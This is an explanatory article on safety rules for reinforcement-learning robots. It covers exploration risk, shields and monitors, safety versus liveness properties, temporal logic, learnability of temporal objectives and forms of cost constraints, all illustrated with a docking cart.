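# Safety rules for learning robots: making them checkable without blocking useful exploration

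## How a robot learns by trial, and what its safety rules must do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical score for the result, and adjusting its behaviour to raise the score. The score measures how good the outcome was but doesn't show the correct action, so the program has to try other actions to find out whether they do better. Programs have learned backgammon and Go this way, and engineers use the same method to train machines that walk, grasp, fly and drive.

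A robot learning by trial will make mistakes, and because it has motors and mass, some of them can cause physical damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) contrasts Atari video games, where the worst result is a lost score, with a robot helicopter, which can hit the ground if it tries the wrong action. Engineers therefore do much of the training in simulation. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the long and possibly unsafe interaction that learning requires. But no simulator captures every complex situation, so some of the learning will probably always have to happen on the real robot. During that time, the robot needs safety rules that hold before anyone has data on what its actions do.

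### The parts of the learning problem

Suppose a cart must learn to dock quickly at a station 0.5 m short of a loading edge, without ever crossing the edge. Every 0.1 s it chooses between braking at 2 m/s², coasting, and accelerating at 1 m/s². Its top speed is 2 m/s, and braking can stop it but cannot send it backwards. Its distance to the edge is *d* metres and its speed is *v* metres per second.

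The cart's state is the pair (*d*, *v*), and its actions are braking, coasting and accelerating. From *d* = 3 and *v* = 1, one step of accelerating leads to *d* = 2.895 and *v* = 1.1, while one step of braking leads to *d* = 2.91 and *v* = 0.8. After each step the cart receives a single number, the reward. In this example, the reward is −1 for every step until the cart has stopped at the station, so a quick docking earns a higher total reward than a slow one. An episode is one run from the starting point to the station or over the edge, after which someone puts the cart back at the start. The policy is the learned rule the cart uses to pick an action in each state. It may be a table or a large neural network, and learning means changing it.

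These parts make up a Markov decision process, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) writes as a tuple (*S*, *A*, *T*, *r*, *γ*). *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the cart's brakes fade as they heat up, (*d*, *v*) no longer satisfies that assumption, and the engineer has to add brake temperature to the state.

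The quantity to maximise is the expected value of the return, the discounted sum of all rewards in the episode:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With *γ* = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later (ten seconds, for the cart) counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

An engineer who knew *T* exactly could calculate the best policy without running the cart. The learning program usually starts without *T*, so it can learn about braking distances only from runs in which the cart brakes.

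### Exploration, and why a penalty does not make it safe

Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. Without it, if the cart happened to brake early on its first successful run, it would keep braking early and never learn that it could brake half a metre further on and dock sooner. The simplest exploration method is *ε*-greedy, in which the program takes the action with the best estimate so far with probability 1 − *ε* and a random action with probability *ε*. Another common method, R-max, treats any untried action as a good one until the results are in. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that neither method does anything to avoid danger. More elaborate strategies, which pursue one exploratory plan over many steps, could do more harm than random actions because following a bad plan consistently can take the robot further into danger.

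A penalty in the reward can teach a robot to avoid danger, but it does not prevent dangerous actions while the robot is learning. At top speed and 1.5 m from the edge, the cart takes ten steps to brake to a stop at the station, for a total reward of −10. Driving straight on ends the episode at the edge in eight steps, for a total of −8, so the cart scores better by going over. The engineer therefore adds a penalty of 100 for crossing the edge, which corrects what the cart eventually learns.

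The learning program receives the penalty only after the robot has crossed a safety limit. García and Fernández (2015) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a robot exploring at random has to visit a bad state before the program can label it as bad. Some methods estimate the probability of ending in an error state, but they learn this probability from repeated visits to such states, which for a helicopter means repeated crashes.

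The random actions continue after the cart has learned from the penalty. Suppose that *ε* is 0.1 and that the cart has learned the ideal approach, which is to travel at 2 m/s until it is 1.5 m from the edge and then brake fully, stopping 1 m later exactly at the station. At each step, the chance of a random action other than braking is 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.067. Three of these in a row from the braking point carry the cart to 0.9 m from the edge at full speed, where it still needs 1 m to stop. This sequence alone sends the cart over the edge in about 3 of every 10,000 runs, even though the learned policy has no fault.

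The same effect appears in a student exercise called cliff walking. The learner crosses a grid beside a cliff and receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state, learns the shortest path, which runs right along the cliff. Because a tenth of its actions are random, it still falls occasionally. A related algorithm, Sarsa, accounts for its own random actions in its estimates and learns a longer path further from the edge. This path is safer, but Sarsa has to fall during training to learn it.

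A penalty discourages the cart from crossing the edge, but it doesn't forbid crossing, as the instruction did. Suppose a faster approach saves two steps but sends the cart over the edge on a wet floor once in a hundred runs. It gains 2 and loses, on average, 0.01 × 100 = 1, so a program that maximises expected return should prefer it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would reverse that preference, but the program should then still prefer a manoeuvre with the same gain and a risk of one in a thousand.

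Krasowski and colleagues add that people often get rewards wrong, whether they write them by hand or have a program learn them from human feedback. They also note that even a correct reward does not guarantee a safe policy, because trained policies do badly in states unlike those in training. Still, the approach needs no explicit model of the robot or its surroundings, and they see high potential for it where an unsafe action causes no major damage. A cart with foam bumpers could learn this way on a flat floor, but the case for it is much weaker at a loading edge.

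A safety rule is a statement, separate from the reward, of what the robot must not do or let happen. The reward ranks outcomes, and the rule forbids some of them however high they rank. Shields are programs that check each proposed action and block or change those that break the rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, treats it as a basic feature of shields that their specification of permitted and forbidden behaviour is independent of the learning objective. The rule also supplies information that the cart could otherwise learn only by having an accident. García and Fernández hold that in high-risk environments a learner cannot avoid every bad state without some knowledge from outside the learning process. Whoever writes the cart's rule knows before the first run that there is an edge, and probably knows roughly how well the brakes work.

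### How the field came to the problem

In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) observed that most researchers in the field had not yet considered risk, and proposed judging a policy by its worst outcome instead of its expected one. García and Fernández reproduce his example, in which two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, plus the same small discounted term. In the worst case, the first returns 44 and the second still returns 310. Maximising the expected return selects the first policy for one extra point, while the worst-case criterion selects the second.

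Heger also gave a learning algorithm for his worst-case criterion, a counterpart to Q-learning. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, called the criterion typically too restrictive. A year later Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in a simulated cliff world where actions had random effects. García and Fernández report that it was extremely pessimistic and did not reach the goal, while a variant that gave equal weight to the best and worst next actions sometimes did. These small simulations tested a criterion rather than a written rule, but they illustrate how an agent that gives full weight to every conceivable disaster may never reach its goal.

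In 2015, García and Fernández sorted research on safe reinforcement learning into two families. In one, researchers change what the program maximises, for instance by subtracting a measure of risk or adding constraints. In the other, they keep the objective and change how the program explores, using a teacher, prior demonstrations or a risk estimate. Their definition of safe reinforcement learning covers safety during learning as well as after it. They also list a drawback that constrained methods still have, which is that someone must pick the threshold and can easily pick one that permits too much or too little.

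A year later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the subject to a wider audience under the name of safe exploration. It starts from the existing practice of hard-coding an override, such as a fixed routine that takes over and gains altitude when a helicopter comes too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they are unlikely to foresee every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid. One alternative is bounded exploration, in which the engineer identifies the region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm and lets the agent learn freely inside it. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a human or another policy has ample time to rescue it.

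### Two demands on a rule

That last proposal depends on where the boundary is and whether anyone can tell when the robot has crossed it. A safety rule for a learning robot has to meet a requirement for each.

A person or a program must be able to tell whether the robot keeps a safety rule. According to Krasowski and colleagues, no formal claim about the system is possible unless someone can verify whether states and actions are safe. The rule must also leave open the actions from which the robot can learn. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* specifies a strong version of this demand for shields with absolute guarantees, which must enforce the safety requirement and allow every action that is safe whatever the environment does next.

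A rule can easily meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Suppose the warehouse manager's rule for the cart is "be careful near the edge". This leaves plenty of room for learning because it forbids no particular action. But if the cart passes the point 0.8 m from the edge at 0.5 m/s, one supervisor might call this careless because the edge is less than a metre away. Another might calculate that the cart could stop within about 6 cm and see nothing wrong. Even a record of every position and speed in the run can't show which supervisor is right, because the rule defines neither "near" nor "careful". Anyone writing a program to enforce the rule would first have to replace it with a different one.

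An engineer who wants a firmer rule might write "never come within 1.2 m of the edge", because from top speed the cart needs 1 m to stop and travels another 0.2 m in the step before the brakes can come on. This rule is easy to check. A program reads *d* at every moment of the run and reports a violation if any value is below 1.2. But the station stands 0.5 m from the edge, so a cart that follows the rule can never dock. The rule also forbids a slow approach at 0.5 m/s, which would be harmless, as well as a fast one. And since the cart never enters the last 1.2 m, its runs can never produce evidence that driving slowly there is safe.

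## When a rule can be checked

A program that reports every value of *d* below 1.2 checks the rule about the last 1.2 m, but it reports a violation only once the cart is already within that distance. "Checkable" can mean at least four things, and a rule may be checkable in one sense but not in another.

### Four kinds of check

The least demanding way to check a rule is to run a program on the log after the run. The rule must be precise enough for the program to apply, and the log must record every quantity in the rule often enough. Suppose the cart may drive at no more than 1.5 m/s when it is less than 1 m from the edge. One log entry shows *d* = 1.05 and *v* = 1.65. The next, after 0.1 s of braking, shows *d* = 0.895 and *v* = 1.45. Neither entry breaks the rule, but between them the cart passed the 1 m mark at about 1.59 m/s and drove too fast for about 0.04 s. The engineer has to record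 more often or give the checking program a lower speed limit to allow for the gap.

A monitor checks the trace while the robot is running. It needs live sensor readings and a rule whose violation can be detected from what has happened so far. If the monitor must also stop the robot, it needs control over the motors or brakes.

Sometimes the check has to come before the action. At 2 m/s, the cart needs 1 m to stop. If it is 1.1 m from the edge and coasts for one more 0.1 s step, it will be 0.9 m away, still short of the edge but unable to stop in time. To reject the coasting, a program such as a shield must predict where it leads, so it needs a model of the brakes and must finish its calculation within the step.

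A proof needs a model of all possible transitions and a description of what the policy might do, and it covers every run that the model allows, including runs that nobody has seen. Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a program proved safe in advance needs no monitor. His example is proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a proof that the receiving computer checks before running the program. Learning complicates this because every update changes the policy. The engineer can redo the proof after each update, or prove the rule for every action that a shield lets through, so that the proof holds whatever policy the robot learns.

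### Safety and liveness

The logical form of a rule determines whether a monitor can reach a verdict during the run. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and if a run ends, they extend it by repeating its last state forever. A property is the set of all runs that satisfy the rule.

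*P* is a safety property if every run *σ* outside *P* has a finite beginning *σᵢ* that no continuation *β* can repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

For the rule "never cross the edge", any trace that ends in a state with *d* ≤ 0 is a bad prefix, because nothing the cart does afterwards will undo the crossing.

*P* is a liveness property if every finite trace *α* has some continuation that satisfies the rule:

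for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

No finite trace can show that a cart has broken the rule "eventually dock", because a cart that has stood still for a week may still dock tomorrow.

The terms "safety" and "liveness" have little to do with danger. "Dock within 20 seconds" is a safety property, although docking late hurts nobody, while "eventually switch off the saw" is a liveness property.

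Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Stay short of the edge until docked, and do dock" bans crossing before docking and also requires docking. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let *P̄* be the smallest safety property that contains *P*, which is the set of all runs without a bad prefix for *P*. Let *L* be the set of all runs except those that are in *P̄* but not in *P*. The runs in both *P̄* and *L* are then exactly the runs in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in *L*. If some finite trace had none, all its continuations would be in *P̄* but not in *P*, and removing them from *P̄* would leave a smaller safety property that still contained *P*, which contradicts the definition of *P̄* as the smallest.

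An engineer can therefore give the safety part of a rule to a monitor and handle the liveness part separately. To prove a safety property, the engineer shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove a liveness property such as "eventually dock", the engineer shows that a whole number that can't go below zero, such as the number of steps remaining, falls with every step until the robot docks.

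### Writing rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for verifying programs, gives engineers a notation for such rules. A formula consists of atoms, which are statements true or false in each state, joined by "and", "or" and "not" and by four temporal operators:

- X φ (next): φ holds at the next step.
- G φ (always): φ holds now and at every later step.
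- F φ (eventually): φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it.

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the others. In the definitions that Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use, F φ is short for "true until φ", and G φ means that "not φ" never happens. Three rules for the cart then look like this:

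- G (d > 0): never cross the edge.
- G (d < 1 → v ≤ 1.5): within 1 m of the edge, drive at no more than 1.5 m/s.
- F docked: eventually dock, where "docked" means that |d − 0.5| ≤ 0.02 and v = 0.

Linear temporal logic counts steps and returns only true or false. Signal temporal logic adds time intervals, so F[0,20] docked means "dock within 20 seconds". It also assigns each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run keeps the rule and negative if the run breaks it. A wider margin gives a larger value. For the atom v ≤ 1.5, the value is 1.5 − v. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. G takes the smallest value over its interval, and F takes the largest.

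The speed rule is equivalent to "always, d ≥ 1 or v ≤ 1.5". Its value at each moment is therefore the larger of d − 1 and 1.5 − v. If the cart starts braking at 2 m/s and 1.5 m from the edge, its log begins like this:

| Time (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 1 | 1.5 − v | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 1.8 | 0.31 | −0.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.6 | 0.14 | −0.1 | 0.14 |
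| 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.4 | −0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 1.2 | −0.14 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The values keep rising until the cart stops, so the robustness of the run is 0.10. If the cart brakes one step later, it reaches *d* = 0.94 at 1.6 m/s, and the robustness is −0.06. That run breaks the rule, although the cart still stops 0.3 m short of the edge.

A true-or-false result would have hidden how close the first run came to a violation. But 0.10 is a speed in metres per second and −0.06 is a distance in metres, so the engineer has to put both on a common scale to compare them. The choice of scale can change which moment counts as the worst.

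Every atom in a formula must be something the robot can measure. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a labelling function that assigns truth values to the atoms in each state. On a robot, that function is a sensor and the program that interprets its readings. In Schneider's software example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the atom "send" covers every way the program can send a message, and some of those ways may be hard to find. The cart has a similar problem if its sensor measures *d* from the front bumper and someone loads a pallet that sticks out 20 cm past it. The pallet crosses the edge while the log still shows *d* = 0.2.

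### Five rules put to the test

"Stay 0.5 m from people" translates into G (p ≥ 0.5), where *p* is the distance between the nearest person and the nearest part of the robot. This is a safety property, and any sequence of moments that includes a true distance of 0.4 m is a bad prefix. The check is only as good as the sensor, which has to detect people who are crouching or half hidden by a shelf. If its readings can be off by 5 cm, a reading of 0.52 m doesn't show whether the robot is far enough away. To catch every violation, the program has to require a reading of at least 0.55 m, so it will also report some distances that were acceptable.

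"Harm no one" also has the form of a safety property, because a single injury permanently violates it. But harm can't always be measured directly. A bruise may appear the day after the log ends, and the robot has no sensor for pain. The engineer can substitute a limit on contact force or on speed near people, but this is a different rule and may miss some kinds of harm. Turning ordinary or legal language into measurable terms is a separate problem.

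The rule "eventually return to the charger" has a checkable atom, since a switch on the charger can detect the robot. But it is a liveness property, so a log can be enough to confirm that the robot complied, though never enough to prove a violation. A robot that hasn't visited the charger for three weeks hasn't broken the rule, because it could still return. Even a log that ends with a flat battery 40 m from the charger is not a bad prefix, because Alpern and Schneider's definition allows any conceivable sequence of states to follow, including one in which somebody carries the robot back.

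A deadline removes the difficulty. The rule "return within ten minutes" can be written as F[0,600] charger, with the clock starting when the robot leaves. A trace that runs past 600 seconds without a visit to the charger is a bad prefix, so the rule is now a safety property, and a log or a monitor can show a violation. Schneider describes the same change in computer security, where "no user waits for ever" is not a safety property but "no user waits longer than a stated number of seconds" is. However, someone has to choose the number. A robot that comes back after eleven minutes breaks the new rule even though it satisfies the old one, so a deadline that is too short rules out useful long trips.

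"Do not surprise people" has no measurable atom either, and whether a movement surprises someone depends on what the robot usually does. If the cart has turned left at the end of the aisle every day for a month, a right turn will startle people, though nothing in the trace of that one run looks unusual. Schneider finds the same problem in rules about information flow. Whether a run leaks a secret depends on what other runs could have looked like, so such a rule does not define a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and nobody can check it by looking at single runs. (A limit on accidents per thousand runs also concerns many runs together, but the engineer can at least count the accidents.) A checkable substitute would be "sound a tone for two seconds before every start", but this addresses only one cause of surprise and does not cover the unexpected right turn.

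### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that prevent violations rather than only detecting them. They watch a program's steps and stop the program before any step that would break the rule. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems are examples.

He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule must judge each run on its own. The monitor has no access to future steps, and the run may end at any moment, so the monitor must stop a forbidden trace even if later steps could repair it. A rule that rejects a trace must therefore also reject every continuation of it. The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, since otherwise it would never act. Every violation of a rule that meets these conditions has a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property.

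Ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the intended one. This matters for a robot that has to learn because, as Schneider warns, the stricter rule may forbid acceptable runs and in the extreme case permit none. A cart that never leaves its parking place satisfies G (d > 0), so checking that formula will not show that the monitor is stricter than necessary.

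Some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting the robot's program. "Return within ten minutes" is a safety property, but the clock keeps running after the program stops. Schneider notes that halting would satisfy the rule if the deadline counted program steps instead. The robot would then comply without returning, even if it stood in a corridor while its battery ran down.

Robots meet this difficulty more often than ordinary programs because they have momentum. If the cart is 1 cm from the edge and moving at 2 m/s, ending its program will not stop it in time. A person can also walk up to a stationary robot, so no monitor can guarantee a distance of 0.5 m. A monitor can block a motor command, but it can only observe time passing or a person walking. An enforceable rule should therefore be about commands. The cart travels up to 1.2 m while braking from top speed, so the rule "command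 full braking whenever a person is within 1.7 m" leaves at least 0.5 m between the cart and a person who stands still. If that person then walks closer, the cart has still followed the rule.

Some monitors can do more than halt the program. Schneider considered letting a monitor replace an unacceptable step with an acceptable one, and concluded that this makes no additional rules enforceable. Later theorists modeled a monitor as an edit automaton, which can hold back the program's actions and insert actions of its own, and proved that it can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

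A rule might require an entry in the gate's logbook every time the loading gate is unlocked. Between the unlocking and the entry, the trace breaks the rule, but the entry repairs it. A monitor that can only halt the program must forbid unlocking altogether, because the program might stop before making the entry. An editing monitor holds back the unlock command until the program sends the entry, and then issues both. A monitor that replaces only the offending step cannot delay an action that has not yet broken the rule and release it later.

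Holding actions back works well for messages and electronic locks, but less well for movement, because a steering command that was right three seconds ago may be wrong where the cart is now. On a robot, it is more useful to insert actions. For example, a shield can brake when the policy has chosen to coast, or take over after seven minutes and drive the robot to the charger. If the trip never takes more than three minutes, the second shield guarantees that the robot reaches the charger within ten minutes, which a monitor that can only halt the robot could not do. The guarantee depends on the three-minute limit, so the engineer needs a model of the trip as well as a clock.

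### Which formulas a robot can learn to satisfy

Some researchers replace the hand-written reward with a temporal-logic formula, and the robot has to learn the policy most likely to satisfy it. Yang and colleagues asked when a learner can guarantee a good result from finitely many samples.

Their standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The user picks two small numbers, *ε* and *δ*. After *N* samples, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the learned policy must satisfy the formula with a probability within *ε* of the best possible. *N* may grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/*ε*, 1/*δ* and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment.

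Yang and colleagues proved that this is possible only for finitary formulas. A formula is finitary if its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps *H*. "Dock within 200 steps" is finitary, but "eventually dock" and "never cross the edge" are not. A monitor can detect a crossing immediately, but no finite number of steps without one proves that the cart will never cross.

The proof rests on two environments that the learner cannot tell apart. In both, the robot starts in a state *g* with two available actions, and each action leaves it in *g* with probability 1 − *p*. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal *h* with probability *p*, and the other action leads with probability *p* to a dead end *q*. In the other environment the two actions have swapped roles. Until the robot has left *g* at least once, it can only guess which action is right. The probability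 that it has left after *N* tries is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and for any fixed *N* there is a *p* small enough to bring this as close to zero as one likes. The number of samples must therefore satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With *δ* = 0.1, that is 161 samples for *p* = 0.01, 1,609 for *p* = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for *p* = 0.000001. Since *p* is unknown, the learner can't choose an *N* that is always enough. The same two environments give the same result for "never reach *q*", which is a safety property.

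Perez and colleagues use a simpler example to show why the endless horizon causes the trouble. The objective is to remain in the starting state for ever, and one action always stays there while the other leaves with probability *p*. Suppose the cart has two brake settings, A and B, where A always holds and B fails once in a million stops and lets the cart roll over the edge. A cart that always uses B is certain to go over eventually, so choosing B instead of A lowers the probability of success over an endless future from 1 to 0, even though the learner may never have seen B fail. If the objective covers only the next 1,000 stops, B fails with a probability of about 0.1%, so a learner that has never seen B fail loses little by choosing it. The engineer still has to decide whether 0.1% is acceptable at a loading edge and set *ε* accordingly.

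Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms. When they lowered *p* from 0.1 to 0.001 in one environment of this type, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

Because the theorem is a worst-case result, there are ways around it, and Yang and colleagues list four. An engineer can use a finitary objective, or one that resembles temporal logic but gives less weight to the distant future. The engineer can also accept a best-effort guarantee, where the algorithm reports whatever *ε* it has reached, possibly the useless value of 1. Finally, knowledge of the environment may rule out the hard cases.

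Perez and colleagues took that last route. They assume that the user knows a recurrence time *T*, the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − *ε*, the run has entered a set of states that it will never leave and has visited each of them twice. Given *T*, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples. If the user knows only the smallest non-zero transition probability, a formula in the paper gives an upper bound on *T*. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and *ε* = 0.1, this bound is about 6 × 10¹¹ steps, or 1,900 years at the cart's ten steps per second. Most real systems would settle far sooner, but the user would have to know that to choose a smaller *T*. Like R-max, the algorithm favours actions with too few samples, so it does not protect a robot during training.

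Work since then has moved in two directions. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives sample guarantees for one family of objectives, assuming a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. It leaves the wider class of temporal objectives, and problems with several constraints, to future research. Other researchers aim for a policy that becomes optimal in the limit, without a guarantee for a fixed number of samples.

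Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do this by guessing the unknown probability in stages. They study reachability, the task of reaching a target state, to which other temporal-logic objectives reduce. At stage *k* their algorithm assumes that every non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2^*k*, and it halves *ε* and *δ* at each stage. If the smallest probability is one in a million, the guess becomes correct at stage 20, and from then on each stage carries a PAC guarantee. Once *ε* is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within *ε* of optimal must be optimal. Because the failure probabilities add up to a finite number, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm eventually outputs only optimal policies. Palasamudram and colleagues contrast this with a method that Majumdar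 and colleagues published in 2025, whose regret guarantee still permits non-optimal policies infinitely often. But the stage at which the errors end depends on quantities that the learner doesn't know, so nobody can tell during training whether it has passed.

In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) say that a guarantee in the limit is close to the best one can hope for with such objectives. Their algorithm is a version of Q-learning without the discount factor, and it never estimates the transition probabilities. On a standard set of benchmarks, it needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the previous method. They assume that the robot cannot stay forever in any region that isn't an end state. The assumption fails for the cart, which can stop halfway and keep braking. They point to a standard construction that merges each such region into a single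 state, but applying it requires knowing where the regions are.

All of these 2026 results apply to the final policy after training in a simulator, where a fall does no damage and is followed by a reset. They don't limit the number of falls during training. The cart can reasonably learn to "dock within 20 seconds" over many runs, but it must obey "never cross the edge" from the first run.

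## Limits on average, in probability and at every step

If the cart's brakes fail once in a million stops, no policy that approaches the edge can guarantee that the cart will never cross it. The engineer then has to decide how much risk to accept and whether the limit applies to an average over many runs, to the probability of a violation, or to every step of every run.

### Seven forms of the limit

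Researchers usually state such limits in a constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. This model adds a cost function *c*(*s*, *a*), separate from the reward, and a threshold *ξ* to the ordinary Markov decision process. The learning program looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose costs stay within the threshold.

Suppose the cart's route to the station crosses a walkway, and the cart must stay off the walkway while pedestrians have a green light. Each step that breaks this rule has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to limit such costs. In the formulas below, *cₕ* is the cost at step *h*, *γ* is a discount factor for costs, and *U* is the set of forbidden states. E and P are the average and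 the probability over all runs a policy can produce, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Limit | Formula | What follows for a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γʰcₕ] ≤ ξ | It may cost far more than ξ if other runs cost less |
| Expected visits to forbidden states | E[Σ γʰ 1(sₕ ∈ U)] ≤ ξ | It may contain many visits if other runs contain few |
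| Probability of any violation | P[sₕ ∈ U for some h] ≤ ξ | It avoids U with probability at least 1 − ξ |
| Expected cost per step | E[cₕ] ≤ ξₕ for every h | Any one step may still cost more than ξₕ |
| Certain total | P[Σ γʰcₕ ≤ ξ] = 1 | Its total cost stays within ξ |
| Certain limit per step | P[cₕ ≤ ξ] = 1 for every h | No step costs more than ξ |
| Certain limit per step, varying with time | P[cₕ ≤ ξₕ] = 1 for every h | No step costs more than the limit for that step |

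A limit on an average restricts single runs a little. If the expected number of forbidden steps per run is at most 0.5, then at most 1% of runs can contain 50 or more of them, because otherwise those runs alone would raise the average above 0.5.

When a limit must hold with probability one, a single log can show a violation. A monitor can count the cart's forbidden steps during the run and report a violation as soon as the total exceeds the budget. But logs without violations can't prove that the limit will always hold, so the engineer still needs a proof based on a model.

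Limits on averages and on the probability of a violation describe a policy's behaviour over many runs, so the log of a single run cannot show that the policy breaks them. To check such a limit, an engineer needs either the transition probabilities, from which a program can calculate the expected costs, or a sample of runs. After 299 runs without a violation, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation is below 1%. The policy has to stay the same throughout those runs, which is difficult when the robot is still learning. Checking a limit on the expected cost at each step requires a separate average for every step of the episode.

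### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policy P stops the cart on the walkway in 10 of 1,000 episodes, each time for 50 steps, or five seconds, of the pedestrians' green light. Policy Q never stops the cart on the walkway, but in 500 of 1,000 episodes the cart leaves the walkway one step too late. Suppose also that these counts match the true long-run frequencies.

Both policies average 0.5 forbidden steps per episode. The chance of a violation is 1% under P and 50% under Q, so the choice of limit decides which of them passes:

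| Limit | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 expected forbidden steps | Passes | Passes |
| At most a 1% chance of any forbidden step | Passes | Fails |
| With certainty, at most 1 forbidden step per episode | Fails | Passes |
| With certainty, no forbidden step | Fails | Fails |

Which policy is worse depends on how the harm comes about. If pedestrians always wait a second before they step out, Q harms nobody, while P leaves a cart in their way. If they step out at once, Q puts them at risk in half its runs. Some researchers limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst few runs. Over the worst 1% of runs, P averages 50 forbidden steps and Q averages 1.

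The policies also differ in how easily tests reveal their violations. P has about a 37% chance of completing 100 test runs without a violation, and the engineer would then estimate its average at 0 instead of 0.5.

### Turning one limit into another

An engineer may want one form of limit but have an algorithm that handles only another. Wachi and colleagues therefore asked when one form can replace another. In their terms, one form can be transformed into another if, for every limit of the first form, there is a limit of the second that exactly the same policies meet. The second limit is a conservative approximation if every policy that meets it also meets the first, even if it excludes some policies that the first allows.

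The simplest transformation sets the cost to 1 in forbidden states and 0 elsewhere, which turns a limit on expected visits into a limit on expected total cost. To get from totals to single steps, Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget *η*, which starts at *ξ* and changes after every step:

ηₕ₊₁ = (ηₕ − cₕ) / γ

Without discounting, a cart with a budget of five forbidden steps has two left after using three. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues derive two theorems from this. The first is that a limit on the expected cost per step covers limits on the expected total and on expected visits. The second is that, among limits that hold with probability one, a per-step limit that varies with time covers both a limit on the total and a constant per-step limit.

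These theorems help an engineer less than they seem to, because the new thresholds are not fixed numbers. With a total budget of 1, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at step 10 meets the limit, and so does a policy that incurs the same cost at step 20 instead. A fixed schedule that accepts both policies must allow a cost of 1 at each of these steps, so it would also accept a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at both and exceeds the budget. In the proof for certain totals, the threshold therefore depends on the cost already incurred in the run, and the cart's state must include its remaining budget. In the proof for expected totals, the threshold depends on the policy, so nobody can write it down before training.

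The remaining theorem concerns the probability of any violation. Wachi and colleagues call this form quite challenging to solve directly, and most researchers approximate it. The usual approximation relies on Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities:

P[sₕ ∈ U for some h] ≤ Σ P[sₕ ∈ U] = E[number of visits to U]

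Any policy with at most 0.01 expected visits to unsafe states has at most a 1% chance of a violation. The learning program can add up visits step by step, as it does rewards, so a limit on expected visits is much easier for it to handle than a limit on the chance of a violation.

Any policy that passes the substitute also meets the rule, but a policy that meets the rule can fail the substitute if its rare violations last a long time. The expected number of visits equals the chance of a violation multiplied by the average number of visits in the episodes that have one. Policy P meets the rule with exactly a 1% chance of a violation, but its expected number of visits is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which is 50 times what the substitute allows. If its violations still averaged 50 visits, P would have to stop on the walkway in no more than 1 of 5,000 episodes to pass.

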